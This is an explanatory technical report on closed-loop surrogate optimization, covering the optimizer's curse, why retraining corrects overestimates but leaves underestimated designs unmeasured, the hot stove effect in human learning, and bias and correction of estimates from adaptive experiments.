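# Asymmetric error correction when an optimizer chooses its own training data

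## What is a loop in which the optimizer chooses its own training data?

Many problems in science and engineering involve searching a very large number of candidates for the one that scores best on a slow or expensive measurement. A candidate, called a *design* in this report, may be a molecule, an alloy, a protein or a computer program. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for laboratory scientists, gives the example of a catalyst mixed from ten ingredients. With only six possible amounts of each, there are $6^{10}$ recipes, about sixty million. One experiment in materials research can take days to weeks and cost hundreds to thousands of dollars, so only a tiny fraction of these recipes can be tested in practice.

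The usual approach is to train a model on the designs already measured and use it to predict the rest. This model is called a *surrogate* because it stands in for the measurement, and it is fast enough to query millions of times. A search procedure, the *optimizer*, looks for designs that the surrogate predicts will perform well. The laboratory measures some of them and adds the results to the surrogate's training data. Repeating these steps forms a *closed loop*, and one run of the loop from the first data to the last round is a *campaign*. When the surrogate represents uncertainty with probabilities, the procedure is usually called Bayesian optimization.

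Such loops often work well. *A user's guide to your first self-driving liquid handling lab* cites two examples. In one campaign, researchers measured about 0.1% of the candidates and found copolymers that could protect three enzymes from heat. In another, researchers measured 1.5% of the candidates and improved the stability of light-harvesting molecules under light. In both cases, the researchers knew the other candidates only through a model.

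### One round, step by step

A campaign starts with data from a sample of designs, typically chosen at random or spread evenly over the space. Each round then runs as follows.

1. *Fit.* The researchers train the surrogate on every design measured so far.
2. *Search.* The optimizer queries the surrogate at a great many unmeasured designs, at almost no cost.
3. *Choose.* An *acquisition rule* turns the surrogate's output into a score for each design. The design with the highest score goes forward, or a batch of high scorers does.
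4. *Measure.* The laboratory, or an accurate but slow simulator, returns the value of each chosen design, usually with some noise.
5. *Retrain.* The new results join the old ones and the surrogate learns from both. Its ranking of the unmeasured designs changes, and the next round starts from the new ranking.

The campaign stops when the budget runs out, a design is good enough, or further rounds bring little improvement. The researchers then usually recommend the best design they have measured.

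In the laboratory campaign of *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, the designs were protein variants and the measurement was the yield of a chemical product. The surrogate was an ensemble of five neural networks, each trained on a random 90% of the data. The other components differ from field to field, but the order of the steps is nearly the same.

The most consequential differences between campaigns are in step 3. The simplest acquisition rule is *greedy selection*, which measures the designs with the highest predicted value, regardless of how certain the prediction is. This is pure *exploitation*, which means using what the surrogate already predicts to be good. *Exploration* means measuring designs the surrogate is uncertain about in order to learn from them. Most common rules mix the two, for instance by ranking designs on a plausible upper value instead of the predicted one.

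### Frozen and retrained surrogates

Without steps 4 and 5, the loop is no longer closed. The surrogate learns once from old data and is not updated, and the optimizer's top-ranked candidate is the final answer. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this setting, known as offline optimization. People use it when measurements are expensive, slow or risky, but it leaves no way for new results to correct a poor decision.

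Poor decisions are likely because the optimizer picks the designs with the highest predictions. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025), a study of glider wings, notes that these tend to be designs rare or absent in the training data, where the prediction error happens to be favorable. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, found the same problem when designing inductors for microchips. They call this the "optimization illusion." The surrogate predicts that a layout will meet its target almost exactly, but a full electromagnetic simulation shows it missing by a wide margin, even though the surrogate had passed its accuracy test on held-out data.

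Good average accuracy in a surrogate model does not protect an optimizer from bad choices. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that a surrogate can come arbitrarily close to a perfect $R^2$, the standard measure of fit, and still rate the worst candidate highest. Balkanski and Singer, whose result Qian and colleagues review, studied convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and so have no misleading local minima. There is a class of these functions, with values between 0 and 1, that a learner can predict with small average error and an optimizer can minimize efficiently if it can query them. But if the samples are fixed in advance and their number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, no algorithm can guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 1/2 above the minimum. A closed loop restores the optimizer's ability to choose which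 points to query.

Two words for the surrogate's errors will be needed throughout. A *false high* is a design whose predicted value lies above its true value, and a *false low* is one whose predicted value lies below it. Neither word measures what a campaign loses. For that the standard quantity is *regret*, the value given up by using the chosen design instead of the best one. If $f$ is the true value, $x^*$ the best design and $x_t$ the design chosen in round $t$, then the regret of that round is

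$$r_t = f(x^*) - f(x_t),$$

and the sum over all rounds is the cumulative regret. Someone who has to live with every design along the way cares about the sum. Someone who wants one good molecule at the end cares only about the regret of the final recommendation.

Ma and Zhao measured the two quantities separately in an experiment. They tested all 1,152 settings of a machine-learning program, so they knew the true best, and trained a surrogate only on settings from the worse half. When the surrogate was trusted without any check, the setting it ranked highest had a predicted score of 0.43 but an actual score of 0.34. This false high was 22% of the whole range of scores. The regret was 38% of the range, because the surrogate had ranked much better settings lower.

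### The optimizer's curse

That surrogate was trained on a lopsided sample, but even a surrogate with no overall bias tends to overestimate how good its top pick is. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

If a surrogate predicts the values of three molecules that would all measure exactly 50, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, each prediction is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest of the three predictions averages 58.5, and with ten such molecules the highest averages 65.4. These averages are calculated from Smith and Winkler's figures of 0.85 and 1.54 standard deviations. Picking the highest prediction selects partly for high true values and partly for errors that happen to be upward. In this example the true values are all equal, so it selects only for error.

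The result does not depend on the molecules being equal, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof of two lines. Let $a$ be the design with the highest prediction and $b$ the design that is truly best, and write $p$ for predicted and $v$ for true value. Then

$$p(a) - v(a) \;\ge\; p(a) - v(b) \;\ge\; p(b) - v(b).$$

The first step holds because $b$ is at least as good as $a$, and the second because $a$ has at least as high a prediction as $b$. The right side is the surrogate's error on one fixed design, which averages zero. So the left side, the amount by which the top pick falls short of its prediction when measured, averages zero or more.

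The curse shrinks when the designs differ in true value. If the three molecules are worth 40, 50 and 60, the surrogate picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 5.4. If they are worth 30, 50 and 70, it picks the best one 92% of the time and the average disappointment is 2.1. (The original article reported disappointments of 2.2 and 0.5. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected these figures, which were too low because of an error in their simulation.) The curse also shrinks when errors are correlated, because an error that raises every prediction equally doesn't change how the designs rank. A surrogate's errors on similar molecules are usually similar, so a million close variants of one molecule offer far fewer than a million independent chances of a lucky error.

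A wider search, by contrast, increases over-prediction, though slowly. Ma and Zhao show that if errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected over-prediction for the top-ranked of $N$ candidates is at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$, and that growth of this order can occur. For a million candidates, the bound is about $7.4\sigma$.

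The curse distorts the winner's estimated value. Whether the winner was a good choice is a separate question, and it depends just as much on the other designs, including any whose values were underestimated. Among three identical molecules, for example, no choice can be wrong, so the regret is zero even though the average disappointment is 8.5.

### Predictions with a spread

To explore at all, a loop needs to know where its surrogate is unsure. The most widely used surrogate that supplies this is the *Gaussian process*. It gives two numbers for every design, measured or not: a predicted value and a spread, which is the standard deviation of the values still plausible there. It starts from the assumption that the values of any set of designs follow a joint normal distribution, in which a function called the kernel sets how strongly two designs vary together. Similar designs vary together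 closely and dissimilar ones hardly at all. A measurement therefore tells a great deal about its neighbors and little about distant designs. With the commonest kernel, and a single noise-free measurement $y$ at distance $d$ from the design in question, the formulas in Yu and colleagues reduce to

$$\text{predicted value} = m + (y-m)\,e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}, \qquad \text{spread} = s\sqrt{1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}},$$

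where $m$ and $s$ are the value and the spread assumed before any data came in, and $\ell$ is the length over which similarity fades. At the measured design itself the spread is zero. One length $\ell$ away it has already climbed back to 80% of $s$, and at two lengths to 99%, while the prediction has returned most of the way to $m$. So far from the data a Gaussian process predicts something close to the assumed average and attaches a wide spread to it.

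Gramacy's textbook chapter *Optimization* illustrates what follows with a small example in which lower values are better. The measurements are at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 12 along a line, and the lowest is at 3. The predicted values are also lowest near 3. They are higher in the gap between 4 and 12, but the spread of plausible values there is so wide that it extends well below the lowest measurement. A greedy rule uses only the predicted values, so it measures next to 3 again.

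### Where the labels come from

A region like that gap can become a *blind spot*, where the loop leaves designs unmeasured because its model rates them poorly. If the best designs lie in a blind spot, the campaign may settle on a worse group of designs, which is called *premature convergence*.

Gramacy ran a greedy loop 100 times on a standard test problem with two variables. Each run began with 12 random measurements and could make up to 50 in total. The rest of the procedure was deterministic, so the initial 12 points determined where each run ended. The runs ended in three or four different places, only one of which can hold the best value. "Clearly this is not a global optimization tool," Gramacy remarks. The search step was partly responsible, because it always started from the best design so far. Adding other starting points sometimes helped a little and sometimes hurt. The greedy loop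 still did much better than a conventional optimizer that had the same budget but no surrogate.

The surrogate is retrained each round on new measurements, but these are not a fair sample of the space, because the surrogate's own ratings decide which designs the laboratory measures. If the surrogate wrongly puts a design at the top of the ranking, the laboratory measures it and the error is exposed. A design that is wrongly ranked far down may never be measured, so retraining may never correct that error. On one artificial problem with several peaks, Ma and Zhao found that runs measuring only the predicted best designs concentrated their measurements in a deceptive region, while the surrogate still lacked a usable model of the region that held the true optimum.

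## Why does testing the predicted best correct overestimates but not underestimates?

A surrogate may err upward as often as downward, and retraining treats every measurement alike. The asymmetry comes from three premises about what the loop measures and what it learns from the result:

1. The surrogate gets a *label*, a measured value to learn from, only for designs that the laboratory measures.
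2. The laboratory measures only the designs that the surrogate rates highest at the time.
3. A label changes the surrogate's predictions mainly for the measured design and for designs similar to it.

A label mainly changes the model's predictions for similar candidates, so testing the top of the ranking hardly changes the prediction for an underestimated candidate far below. That candidate stays low in the ranking and isn't tested in the next round either.

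### Five designs, round by round

Suppose a campaign has only five candidate designs. Assume for now that measurements have no noise, that a label changes only the measured design's prediction, and that the laboratory may measure the same design more than once.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Greedy selection measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 3 | |
| Prediction before round 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 5 | A, which returns 5 |
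| Before round 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 5 | B, which returns 6 |
| Before round 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | C, which returns 7 |
| Before round 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | C again, which returns 7 |

From here on, the loop measures C in every round, because C has the highest prediction and each measurement confirms that prediction. D, the best of the five, still has the lowest prediction, and each round has a regret of 3.

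The surrogate also still overestimates E, and greedy selection never corrects this. A low rank therefore leaves errors in both directions uncorrected. Overestimating E does no harm because nobody will use it, but underestimating D means the campaign misses the best design. Testing corrects the overestimates of A and B, which could have misled the campaign, within two rounds.

### The condition for a lasting false low

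Write $p$ for a design's initial prediction and $v$ for its true value. Under the assumptions of the example, and leaving ties aside, D stays unmeasured for ever exactly when

$$p_D \;<\; \max_{s \neq D}\, \min(p_s, v_s).$$

Another design $s$ blocks D if its prediction and its true value are both higher than D's prediction. Its prediction keeps $s$ above D until the laboratory measures it, and its true value keeps it there afterward. If no design blocks D, every design that starts above D falls below it once measured, and the laboratory eventually measures D. So a false low lasts while its prediction is below the true value of some design on which the loop can settle.

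In the example, the smaller of the two numbers is 5 for A, 6 for B, 7 for C and 3 for E, so the threshold is 7. If D starts with a prediction of 7.5 instead of 4, the loop measures A, which drops to 5, and then B, which drops to 6. D now has the highest prediction, so the loop measures it in round 3, gets 10 and stays there. The loop never measures C, but this time that makes no difference.

The condition does not depend on D's true value. The loop would miss D at a prediction of 4 even if D were worth 1,000, but would find it at a prediction of 7.5. The size of the underestimate therefore matters less than whether the prediction falls below the value of a decent design the loop already has. C, which ends the search, is also the only design the surrogate predicted correctly from the start. If A, B and C had all turned out to be worth less than 4, the loop would have tried E, found another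 overestimate, and reached D in round 5.

Noise can cause a lasting underestimate even after a design has been measured. In the version where D starts at 7.5, a bad sample might make the laboratory record 6 instead of 10. If the surrogate makes no allowance for noise, its estimate for D drops below its estimate for C, and the loop moves to C and does not return to D. An overestimate caused by noise doesn't last as long, because the loop returns to that design and measures it again.

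### How strong is "never"?

The premise that only measured designs get labels is true almost by definition, although researchers can sometimes import labels from an older campaign or a published dataset. The premise that the laboratory measures only the top-ranked designs is exactly true for greedy selection and approximately true for other acquisition rules. Any rule that occasionally measures a low-ranked design could measure D.

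Greedy selection keeps the five-design loop at C only because the loop may repeat a measurement. If the laboratory measures each design at most once, the loop moves from C to E in round 4 and to D in round 5. A loop without repeats would eventually reach every design in any finite pool, but the budget seldom lasts that long. If a surrogate ranked the best of the sixty million catalyst recipes halfway down the list, a laboratory testing a hundred recipes a day would need about eight hundred years to reach it. Where designs vary continuously, a ban on repeats changes even less, because the loop can always measure another slight variant of C with a prediction close to 7.

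The premise that labels act locally is the most open to exception, because it depends on the surrogate. Under the Gaussian process formula given earlier, when a result differs from its prediction, the prediction for another design shifts by 61% of that difference if the two designs are one length $\ell$ apart, by 14% at two lengths and by 1% at three. So D's prediction can change without a measurement of D if the loop measures a similar design.

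Under greedy selection, this shift will often be in the wrong direction. Because of the optimizer's curse, top-ranked designs tend to score below their predictions, and the surrogate then lowers its predictions for similar designs. If D were two length scales from A, A's shortfall of 4 would lower D's prediction by about half a point. If a similar design beat its prediction, D's prediction would rise, but D would then have to outrank that design to be tested.

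A more rigid surrogate can also expose underestimates. Suppose the five designs differ in a single ingredient and the surrogate is a straight line, rising from 4 at D to 9 at A. Earlier data fix its midpoint at 6.5. When A measures 5, the line tilts the other way. D's prediction rises by as much as A's fell, from 4 to 8, and is now the highest of the five, so the loop measures D in round 2. The low result at A exposed the underestimate at D because the surrogate assumed that one trend fits all the designs. If that assumption is false, the same rigidity can mislead the search. In the worst case, the fitted line is a *decoy*, a wrong model that agrees with the truth on the design it recommends.

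### What retraining corrects in practice

The correction of overestimates is the easier half of the argument to observe, because each new measurement provides evidence. In *Co4ICF*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed laser pulses for inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers compress a fuel capsule until it ignites. Their surrogate predicts how the capsule will implode under a given pulse. The optimizer, a reinforcement learning program that improves by trial and error, trains on the surrogate. The researchers periodically ran some of the optimizer's current pulses through a slower physics simulator and retrained the surrogate on the old and new results together.

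In one-dimensional simulations, this loop reached 146.1% of the fusion yield of an existing baseline pulse, and periodic retraining kept the gap between predicted and simulated outcomes bounded. With a frozen surrogate, the search stalled at 115.4% and the gap grew until it spiked.

A retrained surrogate also has more training data, which might explain the gain by itself. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave another surrogate the same number of extra simulations, but drew the pulses from the original distribution instead of from the optimizer's current choices. They compared the final pulses in a two-dimensional simulator that had not been used in the search. The pulse from the frozen surrogate reached 126.3% of the baseline yield, compared with 174.8% for the surrogate with extra data from the original distribution and 246.9% for the closed loop. Extra data helped in both cases, but it helped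 far more when it came from the region where the optimizer was working.

*Multiobjective optimization of the dynamic aperture for SLS 2.0* (Kranjčević, Riemann and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of a particle accelerator, supports the same conclusion. The researchers searched for magnet settings for the upgrade of the Swiss Light Source. They simulated 30,000 random settings to build and test a surrogate, which predicted other random settings well. The optimizer then produced 10,000 settings that the surrogate predicted would be excellent. In simulation, most were mediocre, and none beat the solution that a specialist had found by hand. When the researchers retrained the surrogate twice during the search, between 87 and 368 of the final settings beat the specialist's solution, depending on the version. Each retrained version learned from between 5,000 and 20,000 simulations in total,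 fewer than the original surrogate.

Both results support the premise that a label mainly corrects the surrogate's predictions for similar designs. Thousands of labels from ordinary designs did little to correct the surrogate at the extreme designs the optimizer had reached. By the same reasoning, labels gathered around the designs the surrogate currently rates highest should do little to correct its prediction for a good design elsewhere. Neither study tested this directly, because both checked the surrogate on designs the optimizer had chosen. Zhao and colleagues note that their optimizer can only produce pulses resembling those a separate model learned beforehand, so it may miss workable shapes outside that family.

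*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, 2026) varied the layer thicknesses and the ceramic in a transistor module to reduce warping, solder strain and stress in the ceramic. Yeh trained surrogate models on 48 simulated designs, kept 12 more for testing, and then simulated 13 designs that the optimizers had selected. Warping was within about 1% of its prediction, but predicted stress was 26% too low at the designs with the best predicted stress and 13% to 17% too low at the designs that balanced all three goals. Because lower stress is better, the surrogate had overrated these designs. The selected designs clustered near the limits of the permitted thicknesses, where training data were scarcest.

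Yeh then added the 13 designs to the training data and repeated the search. The error fell to 1–3% at the balanced designs and to about 10% at the best-stress designs, where it stayed after another round. Correcting the surrogate's overestimates of design quality made it more accurate, but the optimizers still didn't find a design with lower stress than the best in the original database. The lowest stress that simulation confirmed among their proposals was 12.86 megapascals, against 10.55 for a design Yeh had simulated before the search began.

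The figures also imply that the retrained surrogate underrated that older design. After the first retraining, the lowest-stress designs that two optimizers selected had a predicted stress of about 11.7 megapascals. The older design lay within the space they were searching, so if the surrogate had correctly predicted its stress of 10.55 megapascals, they should have picked it or something close to it. The surrogate therefore probably predicted a stress at least 1 megapascal higher than the simulation did. This evidence is weak, because refining the simulation's mesh changed the stress of some designs by about 15% in either direction, which is more than these errors.

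### The hot stove effect

Researchers who study how people and organizations learn have known about this asymmetry for longer. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either. They used it to explain why people and firms avoid risky and unfamiliar options. Learners, even those who are not timid, repeat what has worked, so they seldom retry an option that at first looks worse than it is, and seldom discover that they underestimated it.

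*The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, gives the example of restaurants. Someone who has a bad meal at a good restaurant stays away and keeps believing it is bad. Someone who has a lucky meal at a poor restaurant goes back and learns that it is poor. The first diner's underestimate comes from an unlucky experience, like the noisy measurement of D. A surrogate can also underrate a design that nobody has measured, by extrapolating from measurements of other designs.

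The asymmetry can arise even when low-ranked options are still sampled occasionally. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a firm that prefers graduates of one university but hires a few from another when it runs short. For learners who average their results, Denrell proves that the average estimate is too low whenever a better first impression leads to a larger later sample, and gives a formula for the bias in a two-period case. The bias fades as samples accumulate. Occasionally testing low-ranked designs would therefore weaken the asymmetry in a closed loop, but not remove it immediately.

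Experiments with people can reveal the value of options the learner turned down, which a laboratory campaign cannot do. In a study summarized by the Association for Psychological Science, Fetchenhauer and Dunning showed participants short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one in a game with money. Participants underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, but those who learned the outcome in every case became less cynical than those who learned it only after choosing to trust. The error shrank when information no longer depended on the choice, which supports the premise about labels.

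People also generalize from one option to others, so a single bad experience can lead them to avoid many options they have never tried. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) described how selective attention can cause this when a learner attends to the wrong feature and avoids everything that has it. In later experiments, reported in *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) found that people reliably fell into this trap, even with interventions that should have helped them out of it.

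In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) built a child-friendly version with wooden blocks that were spotted or striped, in black or white. In one variant, players received a penalty for white-striped blocks and a reward for all others. Adults tended to settle on a simpler rule, for example that stripes are bad. They then avoided the black-striped blocks too, so they never discovered that those earned a reward.

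Children aged four to seven tried more blocks than adults did and learned the true rule better. Like the adults, they expected an unfamiliar block that resembled a bad one to be bad too, but they were more willing to risk trying it. In the last experiment, Liquin and Gopnik gave each group the kind of evidence that the other had gathered, and each group then learned as the other had. The difference in learning therefore came from what each group had chosen to test, which is also the source of the problem according to the argument about closed loops.

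How easily people fall into such traps depends on the setting. In the simulations of *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, learners got stuck with a safe option when they weighted recent results heavily, or when they nearly always chose the option with the highest estimate, which is close to greedy selection.

The evidence from human participants is more mixed. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) let people draw balls from two identical bags after a rigged start had made one bag look better. In one experiment, about 300 people made draws that could only lose money. Their false belief that one bag was better lasted through 84 free draws if three quarters of the draws were harmless, but disappeared if only one quarter were. This fits the condition derived above, since people have little reason to try the other option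 when the one they chose usually turns out well. But in a parallel experiment where draws could only win money, the false belief faded whether wins were common or rare.

Missing feedback is only one reason that people overlook a good option. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, participants who could see the results of both options still adapted more slowly when an option improved than when it declined. They chose the better option 52% of the time after an improvement and 64% after a decline. When they saw only the results of their own choices, the figures were 44% and 67%, so hiding the other option's results roughly doubled the gap, from 12 to 23 percentage points.

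## Do the loop's final estimates err high or low?

A finished campaign leaves an estimate for every design it measured, usually the average of that design's results. The optimizer's curse makes the winner look better than it is, and the hot stove effect leaves unlucky designs looking worse than they are. Both can occur in the same campaign because they affect different estimates.

Suppose two molecules would both measure 50 on average, with noise of standard deviation 10. The laboratory measures each one twice. It then measures the one in the lead ten more times and the other once more, and reports the leader. The average estimates are as follows.

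| Estimate | After two measurements each | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | 54.0 | 50.7 |
| The other molecule | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| Molecule A, whether or not it leads | 50.0 | 49.0 |

The ten extra measurements of the leader remove five sixths of its overestimate, but the other molecule gets only one, which removes a third of its underestimate. Molecule A leads half the time and trails half the time, so its estimate averages 49.0, which is too low, while the estimate for the reported winner is still too high.

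### A bad start keeps more weight

Denrell works out this effect for a single design. The learner takes $k$ measurements and averages them, then takes $h$ more if the average is above a threshold $c$ and only $l$ more if it is not. The final estimate is the average of all the measurements. Assume the true value is 0 and the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$.

The later measurements average zero, so all they do to the expected estimate is dilute the first impression. With $k=2$, $h=10$, $l=1$, $c=0$ and $\sigma=1$, the first average is positive half the time, and is then 0.564 on average. Those two results make up 2 of 12 in the end, so the expected final estimate is $0.564 \times 2/12 = 0.094$. In the other half of cases the first average is $-0.564$ on average, but the first two results make up 2 of 3, which leaves $-0.376$. The mean of 0.094 and $-0.376$ is $-0.141$. In general,

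$$E[\text{final average}] = -\,\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}\;e^{-c^2k/2\sigma^2}.$$

When the threshold equals the true value, the bias grows in proportion to the noise, and at $\sigma=5$ it is $-0.705$. The bias becomes positive if the learner takes more measurements after a bad start than after a good one. It almost disappears if the threshold is far from the true value, because noise in the first measurements then rarely changes how many more the learner takes.

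Most final averages are also too low. In Denrell's simulation, 58.7% were negative (the exact figure is 58.5%). A positive start ends as a negative average 37% of the time, while a negative start ends as a positive one only 20% of the time. Denrell proves that most averages fall below the true value whenever the noise is symmetric with a single peak and better starts lead to larger samples. Learners who give recent results more weight also show the downward bias.

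### Does a Bayesian surrogate avoid the bias?

A Gaussian process combines results with its prior, the range of values assumed before any data, instead of simply averaging the results. Denrell shows that such Bayesian learners have no bias when averaged over all the values the prior allows, however they choose their sample sizes. A learner that could expect later results to lower its estimate should already have lowered it.

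Even so, most of these learners end up below the prior mean. Denrell simulated the same plan of two measurements followed by either ten more or one more, with true values drawn from a normal prior. When the standard deviation of the noise equaled that of the prior, 53.4% of final beliefs were below the prior mean. When it was five times as large, 57.7% were. (Denrell reports the second figure for a noise variance of 5, but it matches a standard deviation of 5. A variance of 5 gives 55.9%.) Low beliefs stay close to the prior mean because they rest on few measurements, while high beliefs rest on many and can move further away. A minority of beliefs well above the prior mean therefore balances a majority slightly below it.

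The guarantee also holds only on average over all designs, and only if the prior is right. Even without adaptive sampling, a Bayesian surrogate tends to underestimate the very best designs until it has enough data on them. For example, if the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and a design's true value is 5, the estimate after one measurement averages 2.5.

### Competition among many designs

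In a campaign, the bar a design has to clear is set by its rivals. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a general result for this case. They consider a *multi-armed bandit*, a set of options that give noisy results, from which a rule picks one to sample in each round. The rule must satisfy two conditions:

1. *Exploit.* If the rule would pick an option at some average result, it would also pick it at a higher average, all else being equal.
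2. *Independence of irrelevant options.* When the rule does not pick a given option, that option's results have no influence on which of the others it picks.

Under these conditions, each option's expected average after any number of rounds fixed in advance is at or below its true value. The two are equal only if the option's own results don't affect how often the rule samples it. Greedy selection and several exploratory rules meet both conditions.

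In the smallest example, two catalysts each either work or fail in a trial, with success rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The laboratory tries each once and gives a third trial to the better one, or to the first if they tie. The first catalyst's estimated success rate has a bias of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$. If both truly work half the time, its estimate averages 43.75%. The bias comes from cases where the first catalyst fails and the second works, because the first is then not retried.

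Nie and colleagues also simulated five options with true values from 0.25 to 1 and noise of standard deviation 1. After 100 rounds, at least three of the five averages were too low in 66% of greedy runs. If the errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, this would happen in 50% of runs. With two options worth 1 and 0.75, the greedy bias was $-0.29$ after 8 rounds and still about $-0.2$ after 1,000, because the greedy rule never returned to options with poor early results. Choosing at random a tenth of the time nearly eliminated the bias in long runs.

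Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, simulated three options and found the largest bias when one was slightly worse than the others. The bias was small when one was clearly worse, because that option got most of its few measurements early, before the results had much influence on sampling. It was also small when all three were equal. So a campaign is most likely to underestimate designs that are slightly worse than the best.

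### Sampling, stopping and choosing

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) show in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that a campaign's winner can be worse than its measured average. The theorem of Nie and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the option and the number of rounds are fixed in advance. Researchers often stop when a result looks good and then report the best option.

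Data can influence an estimate through three decisions. Adaptive sampling gives more measurements to options that look good, which biases averages down. Adaptive stopping ends the experiment sooner when results are good, which biases averages up. Adaptive choosing reports the option that looks best, which also biases averages up. Each statement holds when the other two decisions do not depend on the data.

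For a single option named in advance, one formula covers both sampling and stopping. Let $N$ be the number of measurements, $\hat\mu$ their average and $\mu$ the true value. The sum of the measurements is $N\hat\mu$, and its expected value is $\mu E[N]$ even if $N$ depends on earlier results. Rearranging gives

$$E[\hat\mu]-\mu = -\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{E[N]}.$$

The estimate errs low when high averages tend to come with many measurements, because the covariance is then positive, and errs high when they tend to come with few. For example, a chemist who repeats a reaction until it first works will, on average, report a success rate of 69% if the true rate is 50%.

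When all three influences are present, the net direction of the bias depends on the procedure. Shin and colleagues show that with lil'UCB, the average for the reported option is always biased upward. This rule samples the option with the highest plausible value until one option has received far more measurements than the rest, then reports that option. In their simulations, the bias was larger when the options were further apart, because the rule stopped sooner.

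### The winner and the rejected designs

The estimate for the same design can err high or low depending on whether the optimizer selects or rejects it. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020) prove this in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* for sequential halving, which measures all remaining options equally in each round and drops the worse half. Every option's estimate, including the truly best option's, errs low when averaged over all runs. It errs high in runs that report that option as best and low in runs that reject it.

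A campaign's results table therefore tends to exaggerate the gap between the winner and the rest. The winner will probably do worse in later use than its measured average, and a rejected design that finished close behind may be better than it looks. The same pattern holds even if the laboratory measures each design only once. In that case, the noise in a result can't affect whether that design gets measured, so sampling adds no bias, but picking the highest result still favors lucky designs and leaves unlucky ones among the rejected.

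Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how large the winner's error can get in loops without a surrogate. In each round, a language model writes four new versions of its own instructions, and the loop keeps the best one if it beats the current version on a fixed set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on 600 separate questions, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points above. When loops with 16 questions started from instructions that were already good, measured scores rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while true accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second.

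These errors lasted because measuring the winner again on the same questions repeats much of the same error. Remeasuring corrects an overestimate only if the new measurement has new noise. Later candidates must also beat the inflated score, so the loop could reject real improvements. Hu and Tang found signs consistent with this but did not establish that it did any harm. In the one setting where they drew new questions every round, the final gain did not rise.

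A more accurate score for the winner would not by itself make it a better choice. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, express this as an identity. If $\hat v$ is the winner's estimate, $v(a)$ its true value and $v(b)$ the value of the truly best option, then

$$\bigl(\hat v - v(a)\bigr) - \bigl(\hat v - v(b)\bigr) = v(b)-v(a) = \text{regret}.$$

The estimate cancels out. Correcting it reduces regret only if the correction changes which design the researchers choose.

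### How to correct the estimates

The simplest remedy is to measure the winner again and average only the new results. Researchers need to reserve some budget for this, and the errors in the new measurements must be independent of the old ones. In the language-model loops, Hu and Tang tested the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, at a tenth of the cost of the search. Retesting removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as a typical gain. They estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions. If researchers remeasure several finalists and report the highest new average, the optimizer's curse returns on a smaller scale.

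With *data splitting*, the laboratory measures a design twice each time the loop picks it, and only the first result guides the search. The average of the second results is unbiased for every measured design, but the estimate uses only half the data. In short simulated runs, Nie and colleagues found that the mean squared error, which includes both bias and random scatter, was 1% to 35% higher than with no correction. They also tested a method that models how the selection rule shaped the data. It removed at least 82% of the bias and reduced the mean squared error, but it requires knowing the rule exactly and adding random noise to its choices.

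Another approach gives more weight to results that were unlikely to be collected. *Inverse propensity weighting*, which *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) describes as standard for adaptive designs, estimates the value of design $w$ over $T$ rounds as

$$\hat v(w) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\mathbf 1(\text{design } w \text{ measured in round } t)}{e_t(w)}\; y_t,$$

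where $y_t$ is the result and $e_t(w)$ the probability, given the earlier data, that the loop would pick $w$ in that round. A result that had a 5% chance of being collected counts twenty times. This removes the sampling bias, but a few heavily weighted results can dominate the estimate. In the simulations of Nie and colleagues, its mean squared error was 2.4 to 4 times that of the plain average.

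Hadad and colleagues reduce this problem by giving less weight to rounds in which the design was unlikely to be selected. Their method gives valid confidence intervals in long experiments if the selection probabilities are known, never reach zero and shrink slowly enough. Greedy selection doesn't meet these conditions because it gives low-ranked designs zero probability. For such rules they point to *confidence sequences*, intervals that remain valid whatever the sampling rule and whenever the experiment stops. These intervals are often wide, and they require a known limit on the range or variance of the results.

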